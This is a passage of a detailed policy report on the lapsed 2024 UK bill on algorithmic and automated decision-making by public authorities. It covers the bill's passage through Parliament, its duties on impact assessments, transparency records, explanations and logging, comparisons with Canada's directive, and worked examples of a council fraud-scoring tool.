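# Lord Clement-Jones' 2024 Bill on Algorithmic Decision-Making by UK Public Authorities

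## Where the bill came from and what happened to it in Parliament

The Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] was a proposed law on how public bodies in England and Wales use software to make decisions about people. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced it in the House of Lords on 9 September 2024. It would have required public authorities to assess these systems before using them, publish records of them, explain decisions to the people affected and give those people an independent way to seek redress. The Lords passed the bill without amendment on 7 February 2025. It never became law, because the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026 while it was still waiting in the Commons.

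An algorithm here is usually a set of rules or a statistical model that takes data about a person and produces a score, a category or a recommendation. Sometimes that output is the decision, but often an official sees it first and then decides. For example, a council's software might give each benefit claim a fraud risk score, and staff would look more closely at the claims with high scores. The bill covered both arrangements, since UK Parliament's text defined the systems as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers".

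Baroness Freeman of Steventon, who used to oversee online tools that help cancer patients and doctors choose treatments, told the Lords why a tool that only advises still needs care. Such a tool reports what happened in the past to people with similar characteristics. An experienced doctor who notices that the tool leaves out a patient's frailty will discount the result, but an official who does not know what is missing has no reason to do so.

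A private member's bill is one that an individual member of either House proposes without government backing. The Lords hold a ballot at the start of a session to set the order of the first 25 bills, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024), and the 2024 ballot took place on 19 July. Few private members' bills pass. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, rates those from the Lords "extremely unlikely to become law", since in practice they need to pass their second reading in the Commons without debate and without any MP objecting.

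### The cases Clement-Jones cited

In the second reading debate on 13 December 2024, Clement-Jones based his argument for the bill on a series of cases, several of which came from campaign groups' investigations. Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces the speeches from Hansard, the official record.

In 2020 the pandemic stopped A-level and GCSE exams, and an algorithm estimated the grades instead. Clement-Jones said that students from lower-income areas in particular had unfairly missed out on university places. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, described the flaw more exactly, saying that the method changed a candidate's result because of how earlier, similar candidates had done. This is the clearest case on the list in which the algorithm's output was more or less the decision, and it affected a whole year group.

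The Home Office's visa tool sorted applications, and officials then decided each one. Clement-Jones described a three-tier system with "a speedy boarding lane" for white people from favoured countries. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, after the digital rights group Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it. Because the dispute ended in an agreement, no court ruled on the charge of racism. Bias in the sorting could still have shaped a case before an official opened the file. Clement-Jones also pointed to a tool then still in use, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which uses biometric and criminal records to rank deportation cases. Privacy International, a campaign group, fears that officials may accept its recommendations without proper scrutiny.

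His largest numbers came from *Poverty Panopticon*, a report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. By his account, councils' algorithms secretly gave fraud risk scores to 540,000 people applying for housing benefit or council tax support. Commercial algorithms processed the data of 1.6 million people in social housing to predict who would fail to pay rent, and other tools used the data of more than 250,000 people to predict abuse, homelessness or unemployment. The secrecy matters because people cannot challenge a score they do not know about. The numbers are good evidence of how far the practice had spread, but they do not show how often the scores were wrong.

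Clement-Jones said that Big Brother Watch had used freedom of information requests to find that a flawed algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. He said this led to needless investigations affecting thousands of households a month, but he did not say that these claimants lost their benefit. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of claims that the algorithm flagged.

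Until 2021, Durham Police used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool to predict whether a suspect would reoffend, and the prediction informed charging decisions. One input was the suspect's postcode, which can act as a proxy for poverty or ethnicity even when a model has no data on either. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, recalled a witness telling the committee that criminal risk tools are not used to find insider traders and rely on "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people".

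Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, differs from the other examples because the bill may not have covered it. The false shortfalls it reported led to the prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. The bill exempted systems that merely automate a well-understood calculation, and bookkeeping software of this kind might count as one. Clement-Jones used the case for the narrower purpose of showing how hard it is to get redress "once the computer says no".

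In the visa, benefit and policing cases, officials were still involved in the outcome. Data-protection law reserved its special safeguards for solely automated decisions, those with no meaningful human involvement, so a rule limited to full automation would have missed much of what Clement-Jones was complaining about. That is probably why he drafted the bill so broadly, as he had been doing for some time.

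### The 2021 bill and the 2024 amendment

Clement-Jones introduced a first version, the Public Authority Algorithm Bill, on 29 November 2021. Its purpose, according to the long title in UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL]*, was to regulate automated decision-making in the public sector and require an algorithmic impact assessment whenever a public authority procured or developed a system. It would also have created a "Minister for standards in algorithm use". The bill had its first reading but went no further before the session ended, as Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL] 2021-22* records. Later versions kept the impact assessment but dropped the minister.

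He next tried to attach the idea to a government bill, which often has a better chance of passing because ministers find parliamentary time for their own legislation. He chose the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the Conservative government's data reform, and UK Parliament's published version of his amendment is dated 19 February 2024. The amendment would have placed a general duty on public authorities to "have due regard" to ensuring that their automated decision systems are responsible and minimise harm. It set out this duty under eight headings, including security, fairness, proportionality and the safeguarding of democracy. An authority would also have had to complete an impact assessment before using or procuring a system, review the assessment on a schedule and publish it in an accessible form. Outsiders would have scrutinised the system's accuracy and, separately, the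 assessment.

In *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024), JUSTICE, a law reform organisation, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, urged peers to support the clause. They objected that the government had adopted principles for AI without giving them legal force, so a person had to suffer harm first and then find an older law under which to challenge it. A duty to have due regard, which they likened to the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, would require the authority to consider harm beforehand. They wanted the duty to cover partly automated decisions, as well as decisions made with data that doesn't identify anyone, which fall outside the data-protection regulator's remit.

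According to the same briefing, the definition of an automated decision system followed a Washington State bill that did not pass, and the impact assessment followed Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Clement-Jones later cited the Canadian directive as the basis of his 2024 bill and called it "perfectly practical". Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho, who chaired the design panel for the government's new digital centre, had understood that the Canadian rules were heavy and resource-intensive to put into practice. She still had more sympathy for the bill than for the civil servants who thought regulation unnecessary.

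Alongside the general duty, Clement-Jones tabled a clause that would have written into law the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the government's template for publicly describing its algorithmic tools. He also offered weaker fallbacks, the mildest of which would have let ministers decline to require any reporting if they gave Parliament their reasons every six months. Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP and then the opposition's spokesperson, had proposed an equivalent clause in the Commons in May 2023. The Conservative minister, Sir John Whittingdale, rejected it, saying the standard was still maturing, and a Labour minister gave Clement-Jones much the same answer nineteen months later.

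The data bill fell when Parliament broke up for the July 2024 general election. The bill Clement-Jones introduced that September kept the impact assessment and replaced the general duty with specific obligations. It added a transparency record for each system, notice on a public register, personal explanations, staff training and logging. It also barred systems whose suppliers or design prevented proper scrutiny and provided for independent dispute resolution.

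In other respects the bill was narrower than the amendment. The amendment had bound private bodies when they exercised public functions or used data that a public authority held, whereas the bill placed its duties on the public authorities listed in the Equality Act. The bill also added an exemption for national security. It dropped the requirement for outsiders to check the impact assessment itself, though it kept external scrutiny of the system and added a compulsory assessment for bias.

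### Passage through the Lords

The bill had its first reading, a formality with no debate, on 9 September 2024. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee then examined whether it gave ministers too much power. The bill left the form of both the impact assessment and the transparency record to regulations that the Secretary of State would write, but the committee raised no concerns in its *2nd Report of Session 2024–25* (2024), published on 15 October. In the same report, it was stricter with a bill on product regulation, telling the government to remove whole clauses. The committee's remit covers delegated powers, so its report did not assess the merits of the bill's policy.

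The second reading debate on 13 December lasted 52 minutes. All the backbench speakers welcomed the bill. Lord Knight asked why it covered only public authorities when private employers also hire, manage and fire people by algorithm. Clement-Jones answered that a government with reservations about his "limited Bill" would have even more about a broader one. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, warned that a large language model may answer the same query differently each time, and that its owner can withdraw the version a public service depends on. He wanted the government to fund models of its own.

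The front benches were less supportive. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, strongly agreed with the bill's aims but criticised its definitions, paperwork and prescriptive drafting. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, expressed "reservations" and said the ATRS and the government's data reforms made the legislation unnecessary. Clement-Jones replied that she had given the word "reservations" a new meaning.

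The House gave the bill its second reading anyway and sent it to a committee of the whole House for line-by-line scrutiny. On 20 January 2025 Clement-Jones told the Lords that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee, and the House agreed to skip the stage. At third reading on 7 February the Earl of Effingham repeated the Conservative objections nearly point for point. Lord Leong, for the government, said that ministers shared the desire for safe and transparent tools and described progress with the ATRS, but he offered the bill no support. The Lords then passed it and sent it to the Commons.

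The bill's smooth passage does not show that peers agreed with it. The Lords rarely vote down a private member's bill, and ministers had no need to try, since a bill without government backing was likely to stall in the Commons. The lack of amendments is also weak evidence of approval. The Conservatives thought the definition of an algorithmic system too broad and suggested in debate that the bill use the one in the previous government's AI White Paper, but they tabled no amendment. The most likely reason is that the main dispute had moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the new government's own data reform, to which Clement-Jones had tabled amendments on the same issues. Peers were due to debate those amendments the Monday after his bill's second reading, and Lord Knight called the Friday debate "a bit of a warm-up".

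### The Commons and the end of the session

Under Standing Order 57A, a bill from the Lords proceeds in the Commons only after an MP tells the clerks that he or she will take charge of it. The bill then counts as having had its first reading that day, and the Commons has it printed.

Nothing in the records suggests that an MP took up the bill. UK Parliament's list of papers on the bill, updated in September 2025, gives the Commons as the current House, but this means only that the Lords had sent the bill there. The only edition of the bill on the list is the Lords print from September 2024. UK Parliament's main page for the bill, last updated on 5 May 2026, names Clement-Jones as the sponsor and no MP. Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, a list from around autumn 2025, gives Commons first reading dates for Lords bills that MPs had taken up, such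 as 17 December 2024 for one on women, peace and security, but the last event it gives for this bill is the Lords third reading. Westminster Brief, another tracking site, labels the bill "First reading" in the Commons, but it gives no date for that reading and lists the last activity as 7 February 2025, so the label almost certainly marks the stage the bill was waiting for.

The bill waited for almost fifteen months. On 29 April 2026, the King's commissioners prorogued Parliament, ending the session that had opened on 9 July 2024 (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill lapsed because a private member's bill cannot carry over into the next session.

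Some published accounts get the bill's history wrong. An August 2025 update to Werner's *UK Parliament Introduces Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Tools Bill* (2024) dates the introduction to March 2024 and lists the bill as still at first reading. In March 2024 the previous Parliament was still sitting, and by August 2025 six months had passed since the bill completed its stages in the Lords.

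Clement-Jones does not appear to have brought the bill back in the 2026-27 session, but he has kept pressing ministers for legislation. On 16 July 2026 he asked whether the government would follow Australia towards mandatory standards for AI (Westminster Brief, *Lord Clement-Jones*). Two months later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a much broader demand in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calling for a new AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that people should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them.

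## What a public authority would have had to do before using a system

Whether the bill's duties applied to a system depended on what the system did, which body used it and when that body acquired it. These limits determined how many of Lord Clement-Jones' examples the bill would have covered.

### Which systems the bill covered

The bill covered tools and statistical models that made administrative decisions about people using public services, as well as those that only informed officials' decisions. It defined a "decision support system" as one whose output was not meant to be the only basis for a decision.

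The bill exempted systems used for national security, a term it did not define. It also exempted systems running in a test environment and those that only apply a formula staff could work out by hand and fully understand. A program that calculates a housing-benefit award from published rates would fall under the formula exemption, but one that predicts which claimants are committing fraud would not.

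Schedule 2 defined "public authority" using the list in Part 1 of Schedule 19 to the Equality Act 2010, which includes government departments, English councils and police forces. Clause 12 limited the bill to the law of England and Wales.

The bill's most important limit was that it applied only to systems that an authority developed or procured from six months after the Act passed. The Home Office's visa-sorting tool was the kind of system clause 2 describes, since it informed officials' decisions, but a similar tool already running on that date would have stayed outside the bill for as long as the Home Office kept it. The deportation-ranking tool in use when the Lords debated the bill would also have stayed outside it. It is unclear whether even a major upgrade would have brought an old system under the bill. Canada closes this gap by treating a system from before April 2020 as new once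 a department changes it in a way that could affect decisions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

If the bill had been in force in 2020, the exam-grading algorithm would have been a new system, so the date would not have excluded it. Its designers might have claimed the formula exemption because the method was arithmetic. That argument looks weak, because the exemption covered calculations that people would otherwise do by hand, and the algorithm replaced the marking of exam papers.

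In Parallel Parliament's record of the second reading debate, Viscount Camrose objected that "algorithmic" could describe any process, even one without a computer. The definition in Schedule 2 was narrower than that, since it required a technology that assists or replaces human judgement, but it was still very wide and might have covered a spreadsheet that ranks claims by size. The Canadian directive uses nearly the same definition but applies only to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada guide lists estimating the probability of fraud and summarising a client's file for an official as in scope, and spam filters and checks for missing fields as out of scope. Clement-Jones's bill mentioned administrative decisions only as something it included, and did not define them.

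Camrose had a point about the drafting, but his alternative definitions would have excluded much of what the bill was meant to cover. He suggested the definition of AI in the previous government's AI White Paper, which was based on autonomy and adaptiveness and would probably have excluded a scoring system whose rules stay fixed after launch. He also suggested the definition in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was based on decisions without meaningful human involvement and would have excluded decision support tools.

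Lord Knight wanted the bill to cover private employers too, and mentioned logistics staff working flat out before Christmas under automated management. Clement-Jones was sympathetic to impact assessments in workplaces but did not offer to widen the bill. It was unclear whether the bill covered even a council's own recruitment, because clause 2 referred to decisions about service users, and a job applicant is not obviously one. The Canadian guide expressly includes tools that screen CVs for federal jobs.

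### Before signing a contract

Suppose the bill had become law and an English district council wanted to buy a tool that scores housing-benefit claims from 0 to 100 for fraud risk. Staff would investigate claims that score above 70. No exemption would apply, because the purchase is new and the score is a prediction.

The council would first have to complete an algorithmic transparency record, which clause 4 required "prior to use or procurement". The record had to describe the system in detail, give the reasons for using it, set out its technical specifications, and explain how the score informs decisions and what human oversight there is. The council would have to publish the record within 30 days of completing it and update it whenever the system's functionality or scope changed. The Secretary of State would prescribe the record's form in regulations that both Houses had to approve. Tools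 used solely to help formulate policy needed no record unless they were expected to determine most of the policy's content.

A council cannot give the technical specifications of a product it has not chosen. But Schedule 2 defined procuring as acquiring something through a public contract, so the council could probably run a tender, choose a supplier and complete the record just before signing the contract.

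Clause 3 required an impact assessment before a system was deployed. The only document required before purchase was the transparency record. Camrose mistakenly believed that the bill demanded "a detailed assessment even before a system is purchased", which he thought unrealistic. He cited clause 2(1), which only sets the bill's scope. *House of Lords sets the tone on regulation of automated decision-making* (2024), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also wrongly placed the assessment before procurement.

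He was right, though, that the bill would cover a pilot in a live service. If the council tried the tool on 200 current claims, some claimants might be investigated, and the effect on them would be the same as if the scheme were not a trial. Canada includes live pilots for this reason but excludes experiments that do not affect real clients. The council could avoid the problem by first running the tool on old, closed claims in a test environment.

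Baroness Freeman wanted more checking before purchase. The cancer tools she had overseen came under medical device rules, so her team had to provide evidence that they worked, and she thought tools for financial and judicial decisions should meet the same requirement. She wanted buyers to ask how accurate a tool is where staff will use it, which may be very different from where it was developed, and whether staff trust its results too much or too little. She said this bill was the only proposal she had seen to settle such questions before procurement.

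Clause 4 of the bill did not require the record to report a system's accuracy, and the outside check on accuracy came only later, in the impact assessment. A council could therefore have signed a five-year contract before learning that the tool performed badly. The bill would not have required the council to do the assessment before signing, though a careful council would have done so.

Clause 8 would have banned authorities from deploying or using a system if practical barriers limited their ability to assess or monitor its individual results or overall performance. The barriers could be contract terms, technical measures or intellectual property claims. Although the clause's heading referred to "procuring" such systems, the text banned only deployment and use, so an authority could have lawfully bought a system that it was not allowed to use.

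To comply, authorities "should require" suppliers to disclose the results of their evaluations, including those of any foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers build other software on) inside the product. Suppliers should also submit the system to the government's AI Safety Institute on request. Baroness Hamwee, who supported the bill, said that buyers find it very difficult to challenge a seller's untested claims and that suppliers often use commercial confidentiality to resist transparency. Baroness Lane-Fox said that procurement was the fifth priority when she and others started the Government Digital Service in 2010, and that they never got to it.

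The ban's weakness was that it did not say how much access was enough. Most commercial software comes with some restriction, and clause 8 gave ministers no power to set that threshold by regulation. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more practical because it contains terms that a council's lawyers could copy straight into a contract. Departments using proprietary software must obtain every released version, and the government must keep the right to test the system for a specific audit, investigation or court case and to bring in outside reviewers.

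### Before deployment

After signing the contract, the council would have had to complete the algorithmic impact assessment before the tool went live. The assessment would have had to describe the system, weigh its benefits against its risks, including risks to claimants' privacy and safety and the likely effects on council staff, and explain what the council had done to reduce those risks. The council would also have needed independent outside scrutiny of the tool's effectiveness and accuracy, and a bias assessment to ensure that the tool complied with the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. These two requirements would probably have taken the most work. The exemption for policy tools would have applied here too.

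The council could not learn much about the tool from a single accuracy figure. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 600 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent. It has classified 9,440 claims correctly, so its supplier can advertise 94.4% accuracy, yet four out of five flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. A tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. A useful assessment would report how many flags are wrong and whether groups such as disabled claimants are wrongly flagged more often. The bill left such details to the Secretary of State, who would have had to consult on draft regulations and get both Houses to approve them.

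The bill also set no pass mark for the assessment. A council that found four false flags for every true one would have to record this, but clause 3 would not stop it from using the tool as long as the tool complied with equality and human rights law. The council would have 30 days to publish after learning the results, so it could start scoring claims the day after finishing the assessment, before anyone outside had a chance to object. Canadian departments have had to publish before launch since amendments in 2023, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Akinyemi pointed out in *UK AI regulation* that the bill required an "accessible format" without explaining the phrase or specifying where authorities should publish.

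Schedule 2 also mistakenly attributed the regulations on impact assessments to section 4, when the power to make them was in section 3. The Lords skipped the committee stage, where someone would normally have fixed this error.

Camrose also objected that the bill required a new assessment "for every update", which he called impractical because systems often change daily. But clause 3(3) required an authority to update the assessment only when the system's "functionality, or the scope" changed. Extending the council's tool from housing benefit to council tax support would have required an update, while a security patch would not. Retraining the model on newer claims is harder to classify, and Camrose's proposal to limit the duty to significant changes would have helped to decide such cases. Canada's directive uses almost the same words as the bill, but the Government of Canada guide exempts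 retraining that does not significantly affect how the system analyses cases.

The bill should also have required authorities to review their assessments on a schedule, as Canadian departments must. A fraud model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because claimants' circumstances change, and clause 3(3) would not have required a new assessment when that happened. The bill relied on separate monitoring and audit duties to detect the decline.

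### The Canadian directive

The bill's statement of purpose, its definition of a system and several aims of its impact assessment closely follow the wording of Canada's directive. The main omission is the scoring system Canada uses to set how much work each project needs.

A department answers a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The data a system uses and its impact on people account for 107 of the risk points, while the section on the algorithm is worth only 15. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the project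 is in.

If the council's fraud tool scored 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, it would be at Level III. With at least 62 mitigation points, its score would drop to 76.5, or 45%, putting it at Level II. The requirements below come from the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | None |
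| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must | The Treasury Board |

The drop from Level III to Level II would matter a great deal because a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Departments also score themselves, with instructions to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On risk questions, not knowing the answer therefore makes the system look safer.

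Lane-Fox, who spoke of "extreme upskilling", and Clement-Jones disagreed about how burdensome the Canadian rules were, but neither gave figures. The secretariat's guidance on the questionnaire does not estimate costs or staff hours either, though the length of the questionnaire and of a completed assessment gives some idea of the work. The questionnaire had 85 questions in late 2024, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and now has 106. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps staff prioritise employment-insurance claims, is 20 pages long. It describes a safeguard the council could borrow, in which staff check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will need no change.

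Early figures for compliance with the directive are low. In April 2024, researchers writing in Western News (2024) counted only 18 assessments published since 2019. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports 22 by that August, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. The directive applies to about 97 institutions. Some may have had no system that needed an assessment, but the secretariat still set a goal in its 2024 review to "increase and verify" compliance, and proposed that a senior official sign a report on each system before launch.

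*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied the federal AI register published in November 2025, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. This total doesn't show how many assessments are missing, because many of the systems play no part in decisions about people's rights and so need no assessment. Older systems also had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), so the 2024 counts may understate current compliance.

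The published assessments have been useful to some of the people affected. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, told Kaye he was surprised to find a detailed analysis by gender and age published with the assessment of a tool that sorts work-permit applications. The published material helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Officials told Kaye that the quality of assessments varied but had improved, especially where lawyers and subject specialists worked on them alongside IT staff.

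On this evidence, Clement-Jones was right that a government department can do the work. It is much less certain that a small district council could. For such councils, Lane-Fox's warning applies more strongly to his bill than to the Canadian directive, because the directive exempts Level I systems from expert review, whereas the bill required outside scrutiny of every system it covered. Ministers could have used regulations to match some requirements to risk, but not to remove the requirement for outside scrutiny.

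### Principles instead of prescribed steps

Camrose proposed instead that public bodies pay due regard to the five principles in the AI White Paper and decide for themselves how to meet them. The principles, which the Earl of Effingham listed at third reading, cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress. This duty would have suited bodies with very different staff and needs, and a small council might have avoided a lot of paperwork.

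Clement-Jones had also proposed a duty of due regard in February 2024, but alongside a compulsory impact assessment. Without the assessment, a claimant who thought the council's fraud tool was unfair would have to show that the council had not properly considered fairness, perhaps with no public document to work from. Under the bill, the claimant could at least see whether the council had published an assessment and what it had found about false flags. However, a general duty could have applied to systems already in use, which the bill did not cover. The two approaches would have worked well together, and Camrose could have tabled an amendment to add his.

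## Duties once a system was in use, and how a person could challenge a decision

Suppose the council's fraud tool is now in use and gives a score of 82 to a claimant who works irregular shifts. Her claim goes to a benefits officer with a recommendation to investigate, which the officer can accept or reject. Clauses 5 to 7 of the bill set out the duties the council would then have owed her, and clause 9 was meant to give her somewhere to take a dispute.

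### What the claimant would have learned

By the time it started using the tool, the council would have had to give notice on a public register that a system would make these decisions "in whole, or in part". The phrase comes from Canada's directive. For all but the lowest-impact systems, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a notice on every channel the service uses, including online, in person, by post or by phone. The bill required only an entry on a register, where few claimants would think to look, and did not say who would run it.

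The duty to explain was stronger. The Bill required arrangements for "a meaningful and personalised explanation" of how and why a decision affecting someone was made, including its potential consequences for that person. A letter saying only that an automated check had selected a claim would hardly be personalised. A useful letter would tell the claimant that her claim scored 82, that the council reviews every claim above 70, and that her score rose mainly because her declared earnings did not match her employer's figures in three months. She could then send payslips showing that her shifts had changed.

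The bill left the content of explanations to regulations. Viscount Camrose wanted it to put more emphasis on explaining decisions in ways the public could quickly understand. Clause 5 went some way towards this but, unlike the Canadian directive, did not require plain language. An amendment to the government's data bill, described in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, was more specific, calling for a clear, concise explanation in plain language that assumed little technical knowledge.

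Clause 5 also did not specify whether the claimant would get the explanation automatically or only on request, or how soon. In a fraud case, an early explanation could warn someone who really is cheating. The Home Office used a related argument when it refused to say which decisions its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) makes recommendations about. It said migrants would submit false information to get a better result. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* answers that such general information does not reveal how the tool reaches a recommendation. Once it had secured its evidence, the council could likewise tell the claimant which facts raised her score without publishing the whole formula.

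### Checking the tool's results and data

Clause 5 would have required the council to develop processes for monitoring the tool's outcomes and checking that its data was relevant, accurate and up to date. Monitoring might show that flags on shift workers almost never lead to a finding of fraud. Checking the data might reveal that the tool still listed the claimant's previous employer. The council would also have had to arrange regular audits and evaluations, which regulations would define.

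Bad data is a practical problem in systems like these. According to Privacy International, Home Office records have listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. In its circular *A5/2020* (2020), the Department for Work and Pensions told councils that they would receive a new risk score every month for each live housing-benefit claim. If an error in the underlying record isn't corrected, the same person can get a high score month after month. The department described its model as a good predictor of a change in circumstances, which is not the same as fraud, but an officer who sees only a high score could easily confuse the two.

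The bill did not require the council to publish the results of its monitoring or audits, whereas Canadian departments must publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. Clause 5 also did not require the council to stop using the tool if an audit produced bad results, although equality or human rights law might have.

### The officer's authority and training

Clause 6 required the council to ensure that whoever made the final decision had "the authority and competence to challenge the system's output". Officials have lacked that authority in some benefit systems. The campaign group medConfidential (2020) examined Risk Based Verification, a scheme that decided how closely to check benefit applicants. It reported that staff could move a person into a higher risk group but never into a lower one, and it found no process of appeal. A new scheme that let staff only raise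 a person's risk group would probably have breached clause 6, because they could not have challenged an output that rated someone too high.

The council would also have had to train staff in the tool's design, function and risks, so that they could review, explain and oversee it in line with the principles in Schedule 1. These principles follow the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) almost word for word, including passages on misinformation and misuse added in May 2024. Recommendations of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are not legally binding, but Schedule 1 would have made the text something public employees "must" follow.

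The principles do not suit that purpose well. They use the terms "AI actors" and "stakeholders", which the OECD defines but the bill did not. They include protecting natural environments and acting on disinformation, which a benefits officer reviewing a flag can do little about. The most useful principle for the claimant is that people harmed by a system's output should get enough information to challenge it. A short list of practical duties, such as checking the original documents before accepting a flag, would have helped officers more.

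Baroness Hamwee doubted that having a human in the loop would be enough. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she said two Home Secretaries had promised her committee that there would always be one, but the committee worried that this could mean "simply a click at the end of the process". Camrose, the bill's main critic, agreed with her, and so accepted the bill's reasoning on this point.

### What the logs would have shown

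Clause 7 would have required systems to record events automatically as they ran. For a decision support system, the log would have had to show whether the final decision followed the recommendation, which could help show whether officials were accepting recommendations by routine. The responsible authority would have had to hold the logs or receive them regularly, so suppliers could not keep them to themselves. It would have had to keep them for at least five years, unless a shorter period was strictly necessary for privacy or security. Any shorter period would have had to be set before the authority used the system, so the authority could not shorten it after a complaint arrived.

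Suppose two officers split the 600 flags from the earlier accuracy example, so that each reviews 300, including 60 fraudulent claims.

| Officer | Flags reviewed | Flags investigated | Investigations that find fraud | Investigations that find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 297 | 60 | 237 |
| B | 300 | 210 | 57 | 153 |

Officer A follows the tool 99% of the time, even though most of the flags are wrong. Officer B follows it 70% of the time, which spares 87 innocent households an investigation but misses three frauds. The council could work out both percentages from the log required by clause 7. To fill in the last two columns, it would have to match the log with the results of its investigations. It would also have to check some of the flags that B dropped to find out about the three missed frauds.

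An officer can have a high agreement rate without rubber-stamping. Officer A might be following a council rule to investigate every score above 70, and if the tool is very accurate, agreeing with it 99% of the time could be about right. Records of how long A spent on each file would help to settle the question, since 15 seconds on most files would suggest rubber-stamping. Clause 7 did not list the events a log must contain, so a log could have complied without recording those times.

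IPIC shows why this information would be useful. Privacy International found that officials must give an explanation when they reject one of its recommendations but not when they accept one, which makes accepting easier. The Home Office told the data-protection regulator, the ICO, that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. Publishing the acceptance rate would help to resolve this disagreement, though it would not be enough to settle it. The bill would not have required authorities to publish the rate, even for the new systems it covered.

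### How officials respond to algorithmic advice

Frequent disagreement with a tool does not prove that the human is improving decisions either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, the same rate as Officer B. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In a European Commission experiment with human resources and banking professionals, described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), people followed advice from an AI that was not programmed for fairness as readily as advice from one that was.

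The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county as they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Workers looked at the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available, but they did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, while hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score.

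The teams had several advantages that a lone benefits officer may not have. About five people discussed each case until they all agreed. They had trained on examples of when the score should not decide the matter, and they knew the details of the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Grimon and Mills think the group discussion and the workers' extra information may have been crucial, but the trial did not test these features separately. It also took place in only one, relatively prosperous county, and the result for the combined measure of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

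Clause 6 would have given staff the training and authority to disagree with the tool. It did not require that they have enough time for each case, a second opinion or access to information the tool lacked. A council would have been wise to add all three for decisions that could lead to someone losing their home.

### When the tool is a large language model

Suppose the council also uses a large language model to summarise claimants' letters, and the summary says that the claimant lives with a partner, although her letter says that he moved out. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords why such a mistake can be hard to investigate. The model's answers vary because it chooses each word by sampling from a probability distribution. Some suppliers offer a setting to reduce this variation, but small changes in the wording of a prompt, even adding "please", can still alter the result. Once a supplier withdraws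 a version of the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original run.

A good log would preserve the letter, the instructions to the model, the version used and the summary. Anyone could then show that the summary was wrong in this case by comparing it with the letter. The log would not show why the model made the mistake or how often it makes similar ones. To find that out, the council would need to run the same version many times on this letter and others like it, but that version may well be withdrawn before the log's five years are up.

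Tarassenko wanted the government to fund medium-sized models with transparent training data and code. A council could get part of the benefit more cheaply by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. It could then rerun the model years later, though it might still know little about the training data. The bill did not require authorities to keep old versions of a model or to be able to reproduce its outputs, although clause 8's ban on systems incapable of scrutiny might have excluded some hosted models.

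### The existing routes of challenge

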